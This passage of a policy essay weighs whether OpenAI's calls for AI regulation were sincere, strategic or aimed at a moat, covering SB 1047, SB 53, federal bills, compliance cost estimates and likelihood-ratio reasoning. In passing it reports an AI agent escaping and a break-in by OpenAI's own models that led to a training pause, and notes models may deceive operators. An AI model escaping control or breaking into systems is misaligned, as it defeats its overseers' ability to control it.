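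The Next Web's account is partly true, because Lehane endorsed the blueprint, which would require an evaluation before public release. But the blueprint would not require a developer to pass the evaluation, so failing it would not block the release. OpenAI was holding Astra to a stricter rule internally than the one it was asking Congress to write.

Altman said in September that he had expected Congress to act after 2023. Senators had received his testimony warmly, so he had some reason to expect this. But OpenAI did little to bring about the kind of law he had described, and by 2025 he was arguing against it. Congress might well have done nothing even if OpenAI had pushed for such a law.

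This time OpenAI lobbied for its proposals. On the day of Lehane's post, it emailed congressional offices and urged them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left to pass a law before the November elections.

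OpenAI also backed parts of a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced it on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, its sponsors spent seven weeks revising their June draft and narrowed its preemption of state law.

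OpenAI had already asked for yearly audits in June, although CBS News called its support for the bill's audit requirement the company's first backing for a federal mandate of outside assessment. OpenAI was now backing a bill that Congress could pass, and it had not backed a binding federal safety bill before. Lehane endorsed only parts of the bill, however, so OpenAI remained free to oppose the rest.

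### The renewed capture charge

Andreessen and Ng made this charge against licensing in 2023, and by 2026 critics were making it against audits, monitoring and security rules. The Next Web argues that rich frontier labs already do everything on OpenAI's September list. Once written into law, it argues, these practices become a minimum that "a large company steps over" but that a smaller one has to build a department to meet. The article adds that the rules for reviewing frontier models are secret, and that the companies that have read them are the incumbents.

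Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed changes to SB 53 would slow newer companies down by requiring extra staff, technology and committees, and could give OpenAI a regulatory "moat". He thought the protections might still be necessary.

OpenAI had used this argument itself in its 2025 letter to Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". The argument was weak then because SB 53 exempts small developers from its heaviest duties. It is weak against the August proposal for the same reason, unless California later extends the law to smaller companies, as Kimura feared.

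Lehane answered that federal rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, and not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He also wrote that the rules should not be used to restrict open-weight models, and that OpenAI had signed the July letter supporting such models. On concentration of power, he argued that public standards would take some power away from frontier labs, which now largely write their own rules.

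This is a good answer for most start-ups. Like Altman's 2023 threshold, though, it would do little to protect a company about to catch up with OpenAI, whereas SB 53's revenue test gives such a company more time. Much depends on what "well-resourced" means. If Congress applied the rules only to companies with both high capability and high revenue, the charge would have little force for American start-ups, but a small company with a very dangerous model would escape the rules.

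The secrecy complaint is more serious because a newcomer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen, even if it can budget for an audit. Lehane wanted clear testing standards and timelines, so OpenAI could answer part of the complaint by pressing the government to publish as much of its process as security allows.

### After the November elections

The political incentives changed again that autumn. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress even while the White House welcomed them. On 1 November, two days before the Democrats won the election, *OpenAI's post-election power play* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described OpenAI's plans for after the vote and predicted "a harsher Washington" for AI companies.

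On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

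They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives the first word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The measure is simple to calculate, but scores are comparable only if labs use the same text and count words the same way. It also does not measure danger directly, since two models with the same score could differ greatly in how readily they deceive their operators. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models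 do.

A rule that a lab must prove its safeguards before going further seems closer to the 2023 licence than anything in the blueprint. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. An agreement among companies would be voluntary, and so weaker than SB 53. If a government enforced the rule, it could be stricter than a licence for individual models, because it would limit what anyone could build.

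They also argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". The risk of falling behind gives a sincere company good reason to want binding rules, but it gives a self-interested company that has already stopped an equally good reason to want its rivals to stop too.

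Within days, Congress had bills that came much closer to Altman's original request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which would give legal force to something like the November proposal. The third is Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. All three conflict with the blueprint on the power to block models and on preemption, so we can infer little from OpenAI's partial support for FRONTIER in September about whether it will support the new text.

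### How each reading explains the second change

A company that wants regulation to serve as a moat would favour a rule that costs its rivals more to follow. The blueprint could have that effect, particularly for government contracts. But OpenAI no longer asked for a power to refuse models, which is the part of a licence most useful for keeping competitors out, and it asked for narrow coverage. The desire for a moat explains OpenAI's proposals on Chinese competition better than its proposals on American start-ups.

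The strategic reading is that OpenAI was trying to shape a law it could no longer count on avoiding. It published the blueprint just as Congress and the White House were starting to act. The blueprint was also milder than the framework Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block a release. This fits the prediction that a strategic company backs the mildest version available when a law looks likely.

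A simpler form of this view is that OpenAI supports rules once they look unavoidable. It supported SB 53 after Newsom had signed it, and the four California bills after the legislature had passed them. Four days before Lehane's September post, Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the company was adding policy staff as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI intensified. Federal oversight was also growing without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to approving models.

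The August request fits this pattern less well. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to SB 53, and it could have waited for someone else to propose them. A federal law also did not look unavoidable in mid-September, when the chance to pass one before the elections had nearly gone. A strategic company might still have called for a law then, since the call earned goodwill and was unlikely to succeed soon.

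The changed-circumstances reading fits 2026 better than it fit 2025. Altman had given only a vague explanation for his retreat from licensing, saying that he had learned more about government. In 2026 OpenAI could point to a break-in by its own models and to measured gains in AI's ability to do research, both of which came before its September proposals. OpenAI published its June blueprint a month before the break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it, but the company was already citing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

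However, OpenAI should have moved back towards its original position as the danger grew. In 2023 Altman wanted a licence for models that did not yet exist. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was urging "extreme caution" about models it was already building, but OpenAI still wanted the developer to make the final decision. A company could sincerely hold this position if it believed officials would use a veto badly, but it would need to explain why publishing CAISI's warnings would be enough to stop a reckless lab. OpenAI's response to the MONITOR Act could show whether it objects to government permission in principle or only to the version Cruz described.

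## Does opposition to regulation count against the moat reading?

On the moat reading, OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 because it would keep competitors out. The company then opposed SB 1047, sought relief from state laws and called government approval of models disastrous, which looks like odd behaviour for a company that wanted regulation as a barrier. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A company seeking a moat supports rules that burden its rivals more than itself.
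2. The rules on offer in 2024 and 2025 would have burdened OpenAI's rivals more than OpenAI.
3. OpenAI opposed those rules.
4. So OpenAI was not seeking a moat.

Astral Codex Ten made this argument about SB 1047, and its author doubted that any of the people who had called the bill a plot by the big AI companies ever changed their minds. They should have changed their minds about who was behind the bill. But that was a claim about one bill in 2024, and concluding anything from it about what OpenAI wanted in 2023 takes several more steps.

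### Do technology companies lobby for moats?

Dean Ball, the policy scholar who later joined OpenAI, wrote more broadly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the technology industry had in recent decades been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". He still thought that regulated companies often shape rules to suit themselves, and that a central AI regulator would also attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens.

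If Ball is right, we should start out doubtful of any claim that a technology company wants a moat. But his evidence is thin. He only cites, in a footnote, Lina Khan's 2017 article on Amazon, where she described the company as plotting its growth around existing antitrust law. The article concerns one company, and a company that works around existing rules may still ask for new ones.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made almost the opposite claim in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, writing that large technology companies are "widely known to lobby for strategic regulation". Their main AI example is that Google and Microsoft pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that build them. That would have moved a burden onto other companies, many of them smaller, but it would not have stopped anyone from building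 a rival model. They also mention that Google's chief executive cited the EU's data protection law as a template for AI, and that some analysts suspected he liked it because small companies struggle to comply.

Neither side supports its claim with a count of cases. Even if Ball's generalisation holds for the industry, it is a poor guide to this dispute, because a technology company that asks the Senate to license its own products is behaving unusually.

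### Two premises that need correcting

The claim that OpenAI opposed the rules on offer is accurate for SB 1047 but less accurate for the rest. The company took no public position on SB 53 before it passed, and the approval process that Altman rejected in May 2025 was a hypothetical that Cruz raised in a question.

A company seeking a moat would not support every rule that burdens its rivals more than itself. As Salop and Scheffman showed, the extra burden on rivals must also earn the company more than the rule costs it. A company may also turn down a small advantage because it hopes for a bigger one. In August 2024 OpenAI may have preferred a federal licence to a Californian audit because the licence would have protected it nationwide. This would explain Kwon's letter, but not why Altman gave up on the licence eight months later.

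### Who would have borne the burden

Opponents of SB 1047 said start-ups would suffer most. Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would give the largest technology companies an unfair advantage. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study that the California Chamber of Commerce circulated, predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave.

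Encina Advisors did not estimate what compliance would cost a single company. Instead, they pointed to uncertainty about the $100 million threshold, repeating Andreessen Horowitz's questions about whether it included researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill had largely answered these questions by then, because its threshold counted only the cost of computing power.

According to a June 2024 analysis for the California State Assembly, the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply. The law would therefore have applied first to whichever companies built the next generation. A year later, when legislators were considering SB 53, which had the same threshold, *SB 53 FAQs* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models that large, so start-ups had little ground for complaint.

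Ball raised a better objection. He estimated that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so a threshold that covers only today's leaders will soon cover much smaller companies. This is a problem for thresholds based on computing power alone. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, notes that the EU's threshold already raises costs for many developers whose models are much smaller than the famous ones. California's and New York's laws have the same scope, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The problem is much smaller there, because cheaper computing does not push a company over their $500 million revenue line.

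Wiener's bill, SB 53, originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and an amendment raised it to $500 million. A later analysis for the California State Assembly lists the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The amendment freed companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heaviest duties, and those are the companies most likely to be catching up with the leaders. An incumbent that wanted SB 53 as a moat should have opposed the amendment, and there is no public sign that OpenAI did.

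So the premise that these rules burdened rivals more is mostly false. A company's opposition to a law that applies to it but exempts its small competitors is very weak evidence about whether it would want a law that keeps them out.

Meta is the main exception, because SB 1047 was harder on companies that publish their models. The June draft held the original developer responsible for other people's modified versions until someone had retrained the model with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training used. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to hurt Meta, SB 1047 would have been a good opportunity, so OpenAI's opposition to the bill does count against that version of the moat reading.

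### What the rules would have cost

Published estimates of compliance costs are rough, and most come from people who have taken a side in the debate, but they are good enough to show whether the cost of paperwork and testing could have kept out a serious rival.

The official American estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. In the Federal Register (2024), the department put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It thought the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies, all "well-resourced". Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours each. Because 15 is the top of the department's range, this is the lowest possible average. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours. Trade groups told the department that its estimate was far too low, and the head of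 a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several leading language models to estimate how many hours it would take to comply with New York's RAISE Act, based on the bill's text. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is a weak method, as the spread of estimates suggests. But Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to make the burden look small, and the draft he used was stricter than the law New York enacted.

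The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft duties for general-purpose models, the heaviest version then under negotiation. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter European rules and later supported SB 1047. The analysis assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months or more, at San Francisco salaries, as well as outside evaluators, technical documents and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total comes to about €1.4 million.

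The table compares these figures with a $100 million training run, the smallest that SB 1047 would have covered. It values each hour of work at $395, the highest hourly rate in Rinehart's article, and converts euros to dollars one to one.

| Rule | Estimated burden on one company | Approximate cost | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year | $130,000 | 0.1% |
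| The same rule, business critic's figure | Not given in hours | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | $420,000 to $1.1 million | 0.4% to 1.1% |
| European Parliament's draft, 2023 | Staff, outside testing and documents for one model | $1.4 million | 1.4% |

None of these costs would stop a company that can pay for the training run. Even if every estimate were ten times too low, the European rules would add 14 per cent to a $100 million run, which would hurt, but only 1.4 per cent to a $1 billion run. Budgets were heading towards the larger figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the training run for GPT-4 at $41 million, and quotes a prediction that frontier models would cost about $1 billion each in 2024 and about $10 billion in the next generation.

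Vipra and Korinek are right that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more on smaller developers. By the Future Society's figures, compliance costs 1.34 per cent of the total investment for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and 0.07 per cent for one trained with 10²⁶, a 19-fold difference. But the smaller developer is already investing about €61 million, so another €800,000 is unlikely to deter it.

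These estimates leave out legal liability, which could be much more expensive than any audit. But liability probably doesn't favour the leaders, because a start-up that causes a billion-dollar disaster can lose only what it has, while a rich company may have to pay for all the damage. Fear of a lawsuit could still deter a start-up's investors, and nobody has published a good estimate of that effect.

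Supporters of the moat reading also can't say that OpenAI wanted a barrier but found the paperwork too expensive, because a cost of around 1 per cent of one training run was trivial for OpenAI too. If the company opposed SB 1047 because of the burden on itself, it must have been worried about liability, or about giving officials a say in its decisions.

### Competition from China and the cost of delay

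Even if the rules of 2024 and 2025 had been good barriers to competitors, OpenAI's opposition to them would count against the moat reading only if its interests had stayed the same since 2023. A critic can reply that OpenAI did want a moat in 2023, but that licensing later stopped being a useful one.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had competitors to fear in 2023. In a memo leaked that May, the month of Altman's Senate testimony, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against competitors, and that success depended on open-source AI. Vipra and Korinek thought he was wrong about the most advanced models, which cost too much for most developers to build. But much of the open competition that worried him was built on models from Meta, an American company to which a federal licensing requirement could have applied.

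That changed when DeepSeek, which no American licence could bind, released R1 in January 2025. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) says that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers could adapt and run on their own machines. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that such models were rapidly catching up with the frontier. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI.

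Under these conditions, a licence could hurt OpenAI more than it helped. It would slow American developers, including OpenAI, but not Chinese ones. It might also discourage American companies from publishing models, giving customers who want a downloadable model even more reason to choose a Chinese one. A company that wants protection from DeepSeek therefore has to ask for something other than a domestic licence.

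Delay had also become more expensive. If a new model raises a company's revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it two months late costs about $17 million for a company earning $1 billion a year, and $200 million for one earning $12 billion. Compliance costs do not grow in proportion to revenue. An American agency also can't impose the same delay on a competitor in Hangzhou.

These changes explain Altman's 2025 testimony fairly well, but not Kwon's letter. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months before DeepSeek released R1, and the bill let developers release models without waiting for approval. Supporters of the moat reading therefore need two explanations, that the bill was a poor barrier in 2024 and that the competition had moved abroad by 2025. Both are plausible, but needing a new explanation for each year makes the moat reading less convincing than a theory that predicted the whole sequence.

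It is also unclear whether OpenAI itself thought DeepSeek had changed its position. In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane singled out DeepSeek as a danger. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* quotes him calling it "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". Two months later, Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek's R1 was not a huge deal. Lehane had a reason to exaggerate the threat, since he was asking for help against it, and Altman had a reason to play it down in front of customers and investors.

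### What a surviving moat motive predicted for 2026

If OpenAI still wanted a moat after DeepSeek, we would expect it to have opposed domestic licensing and sought barriers against Chinese models, especially downloadable ones. This prediction could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than another after-the-fact explanation.

OpenAI had already made one such request in 2025, when Lehane suggested the ban in allied countries. Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto neo mercantilism enters global AI governance* (2025) calls this protectionism presented in democratic terms and compares it with the American campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. As worded, the ban would not have covered all Chinese models, but it could have covered DeepSeek's, since Lehane said Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data.

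The evidence from July 2026 is more striking. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a very capable open-weight model. *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Ball, by then at OpenAI, argued online that the US government should find a way to create regulatory fear and doubt about such models because they hold back investment by frontier labs. A year earlier, he had written that technology companies rarely lobby for moats. He soon backed away from the 2026 post, and one employee's remarks do not establish OpenAI's policy. The article also cites an Axios report that the Trump administration was considering a ban on K3 and other advanced Chinese models at the request of American frontier labs, but does not name the labs.

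In October, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned businesses about the security of Chinese models and recommended Western ones for cybersecurity work. *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes an unnamed expert who attributes her remarks to commercial pressure. That may be right, but she was advising customers, and companies routinely tell customers to prefer their own products.

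Other evidence goes against the prediction. In July OpenAI signed an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports. A company trying to suppress downloadable models in general would not have signed it. OpenAI could still have wanted restrictions on Chinese models, since it might not have considered a security ban premature. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Such limits would bind the leaders first and let cheaper rivals catch up, so they would make a poor moat unless they applied in China too.

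Safety concerns could also reasonably explain OpenAI's requests about Chinese models. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but people who download a model can remove them. Hall makes this point about the growing popularity of Chinese models in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A company could therefore ask for the same restriction because it is worried about safety or because it is worried about its prices.

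### How far the argument goes

How much OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the moat reading depends on how likely a moat-seeking company was to oppose the bill too. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI was equally likely to have wanted a moat in 2023 or not. If a moat-seeking company had a 60 per cent chance of opposing the bill and any other company an 80 per cent chance, OpenAI's opposition lowers the probability that it wanted a moat from 50 to 43 per cent. The drop is small because the bill was a poor barrier to competitors, so even a moat-seeking company had little reason to support it.

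Altman's rejection of government approval should count for more against the moat reading, because approval resembles the licence he had asked for. Suppose the moat reading starts at 50 per cent, and a company that wasn't seeking a moat had an 80 per cent chance of rejecting approval. If a moat-seeking company still found licensing useful and had only a 20 per cent chance of rejecting approval, the probability of the moat reading falls to 20 per cent. But if Chinese competition and the cost of delay had made licensing unattractive, even a moat-seeking company might have had a 70 per cent chance of rejecting approval, and the probability falls only to 47 per cent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much OpenAI's interests had changed by 2025.

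The argument seriously weakens the idea that leading AI companies welcome almost any regulation because they can afford it and start-ups can't. Ng came close to this view when he included reporting requirements among the rules that "pull up the ladder". If he were right, OpenAI should have welcomed SB 1047 and SB 53, which mostly required reports, audits and published plans. Instead, it fought SB 1047 and tried to weaken what SB 53 would require of it.

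On a narrower version of the moat reading, OpenAI may have wanted a federal licence in 2023, when its main competitors were American and most of the costs lay in the future, and lost interest once neither was true. The company's actions in 2024 and 2025 neither refute nor support this, because Congress never gave it a chance to lobby for or against a licensing bill while a licence might still have benefited it. Internal documents from 2023 could settle the matter, particularly any in which OpenAI's staff discussed how a licence would affect Meta.

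## Does the reversal show that the 2023 appeals were strategic?

OpenAI's opposition to regulation is awkward for people who think the company wanted a moat. Other critics draw a different lesson from it, that the company never wanted the licence it asked for. Their argument goes like this:

1. Asking for licensing in 2023 cost OpenAI almost nothing, because Congress was unlikely to enact it.
2. When legislators proposed rules that might pass, OpenAI opposed them.
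3. A company that wanted regulation would have supported at least some of those rules.
4. So OpenAI did not want Congress to grant its request.

On 15 August, The Nation (2024) called the industry's opposition to SB 1047 "a real mask-off moment" after its leaders had talked about extinction and the need for regulation. OpenAI had not yet sent its own letter against the bill. A week later, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote of Altman in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They concluded only that OpenAI's voluntary safety promises might be weak, which is milder than accusing Altman of misleading the Senate. According to Digital Trends, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the two had mischaracterised the company's position.

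The journalist Casey Newton made the broadest version of the complaint in April 2026, writing in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that OpenAI had fought attempts to regulate AI "at every turn". But Newton also thinks that AI chief executives were honest when they warned that the technology was dangerous. He notes that in 2015, long before Altman had a product to protect, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If Newton is right on both points, Altman believed AI was dangerous while his company opposed regulating it, so evidence that he feared AI is not enough to show that he wanted a licensing agency.

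### Why asking for rules proves little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without penalty, whether they are true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a friend tells you which café she is sitting in. But a used-car dealer who calls a car reliable would probably say the same of a bad one, so the buyer learns very little. A warranty is more convincing, because if a year's repairs would cost the dealer $200 on a good car and $3,000 on a bad one, a dealer with a bad car will hesitate to offer it.

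Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted one, because a company that only wanted the senators to trust it would have asked for the same thing.

The request did involve some effort and risk, though. *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (Los Angeles Times, July 2023) reported that Altman had recently met at least 100 lawmakers and that OpenAI was looking for a chief congressional lobbyist. That much effort suggests the request was more than an empty gesture, although a company that expected to deal with Congress for years would want those relationships whatever it planned to ask for. Altman's request also gave his critics something to quote, and it may have made a law slightly more likely.

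Slowing down is stronger evidence of a developer's concern than a public statement, because it costs revenue. In September 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing is not stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). That promise was only a statement, but OpenAI also paused training that month. The pause is better evidence of real concern than anything Altman told the Senate in 2023, although a company worried mainly about lawsuits might have paused as well.

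### What else could explain the opposition

Newton's claim that OpenAI opposed every real rule was too strong even at the time. The company had welcomed SB 53 and was the first American developer to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to its January blueprint for Europe (OpenAI, 2026), which also calls for simpler regulation. By September 2026 it had endorsed the Illinois audit law and parts of a federal bill.

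These exceptions help OpenAI's case less than they might, because SB 53 and the law behind the European code already existed when the company embraced them. Newton also describes an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed because it would have shielded the company from liability for serious harm, as long as the company published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally. Two months later, OpenAI's federal blueprint opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. The two positions are just barely compatible, since the Illinois bill's protection came with conditions.

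The third premise, that a company which wanted regulation would have supported some of these rules, is weaker, because someone who sincerely asked for a law could have several reasons to oppose similar laws later.

Altman may have changed his mind. When he rejected government approval in May 2025, he told the senators that he had "learned more about how the world works", but gave no details. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the senators and witnesses at the hearing said almost nothing about catastrophic risks, and that Altman behaved as if AI had no major downsides. But Altman had talked about the dangers at TED a month earlier, so he had not stopped believing in them. Someone who still feared AI but had lost faith in licensing might have proposed something else to the senators.

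Altman may also have given way to investors or colleagues. OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, six months after the Senate hearing, and he soon returned. Marcus quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who writes that the company has since become a non-profit "in name only" and has pushed its products aggressively. If the people who favoured restraint lost that dispute, OpenAI's policy could have changed without Altman having lied at the hearing. But the passage is about the company's general direction and does not mention licensing.

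The change of government could explain Altman's testimony in 2025, but Biden was still president when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Objections to that particular bill, a state measure, could explain OpenAI's opposition to it, but not Altman's rejection of approval by the federal government. A defender of OpenAI therefore needs a different explanation for each year, while a strategic motive would explain both. This favours the strategic reading, but not decisively, because large companies often have different reasons for different decisions.

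### What OpenAI told Brussels

Later changes in politics or competition cannot explain evidence from the time of the appeals, so that evidence is more useful here than anything OpenAI did later. The best-known example comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which TIME published five weeks after the Senate hearing. Perrigo used freedom of information requests to get the European Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI.

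Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of overregulation and that the company did not say what good regulation would look like.

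In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. A draft of the Act exempted general-purpose systems from the high-risk duties if the developer ruled out high-risk uses and had no reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that the second condition would discourage developers from looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it.

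That is a sensible objection to a badly drafted clause. But OpenAI believed its existing safeguards qualified it for the draft exemption, and described its approach as "industry-leading". Under its proposal, it could have avoided the high-risk duties by continuing to do roughly what it was already doing.

OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. It preferred to rely on the Act's labelling rules. In education and employment, it wanted the high-risk category to cover systems that make decisions about people, but not those that help write exam questions or job descriptions. It agreed that software used to decide whom to hire should count as high-risk.

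Its remaining request is the most relevant to 2025. The draft required a developer that substantially modified a high-risk system to have it assessed again. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes made to improve safety, so that the assessment would not delay them. If such a change turned out to cause harm, the developer would have to undo it and get a new assessment. So eight months before Altman proposed a licensing agency, OpenAI was already worried about procedures that delay releases.

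The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It put lighter duties on the developers of powerful models, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training data. It also dropped the amendment on human-like text. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, who reviewed the white paper for TIME. OpenAI did get what it asked for, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the same kind of system, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's efforts mattered.

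OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its comments on the draft, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The dates favour OpenAI more than Perrigo's headline suggests. OpenAI sent the white paper before it released ChatGPT, and so before Altman testified, although Marcus writes that the company was lobbying to weaken the Act "even as Altman was telling Congress that he supported AI regulation". The white paper was about GPT-3 and similar systems, and Altman told the Senate that even the much stronger models of 2023 did not need a licence. A person could consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and a licence for far more powerful models.

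Altman's own remarks are harder to excuse. In May 2023, the same month as the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the EU's AI Act and that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. The Act was then close to a parliamentary vote, while the American agency he had proposed was only an idea. He later said the company had no plans to leave Europe.

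OpenAI also lacked two of its later excuses in the European episode. The Act was a single law for the whole EU, so the company could not complain about a patchwork, and it could not cite DeepSeek's R1, which had not yet come out. OpenAI still asked for a lighter version. This makes it more likely that the company disliked binding rules in general when they were close to affecting it. It does not show that Altman's request to the Senate was insincere, because the two sets of rules covered different models.

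### What private emails show

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of Altman's private correspondence public. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to suggest an AI project, which became OpenAI, and added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Saunders and Kokotajlo quote this line in their letter without saying that it came from a private email nine years earlier. It is unfair to hold OpenAI to an offhand remark made before the company existed, and taken literally, the remark would mean that OpenAI broke its word whenever it opposed any rule.

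A second, more revealing email is published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In June 2015, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan for the new lab. In the last point, he proposed releasing a "regulation letter" once the lab was under way, with a message that he had "been thinking a lot about what sort of constraints the world needs". He expected more people to support the letter after its release. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

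The email shows that Altman was interested in regulation eight years before the Senate hearing, so he did not invent the idea to protect ChatGPT. It also shows that he thought carefully about how a call for regulation would look, since he planned to present the letter as an afterthought when he already had it in mind. Sincere campaigners also choose their moment, usually because they want their letter to succeed, so both facts are consistent with either a sincere or a strategic reading. Musk was worried about AI and Altman wanted his help, so Altman had reason to please him even in private.

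The case went to trial in 2026. Many of the exhibits concern OpenAI's founding, its money and the fight over Altman's dismissal, and they reveal little about why he asked for licensing.

### How far the record should move a neutral observer

Most of the evidence fits several readings, but it fits some better than others. A likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of an event if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true:

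likelihood ratio = P(event | strategic) ÷ P(event | rival)

An observer multiplies the odds they held before the event by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so the event does not help to choose between the two explanations.

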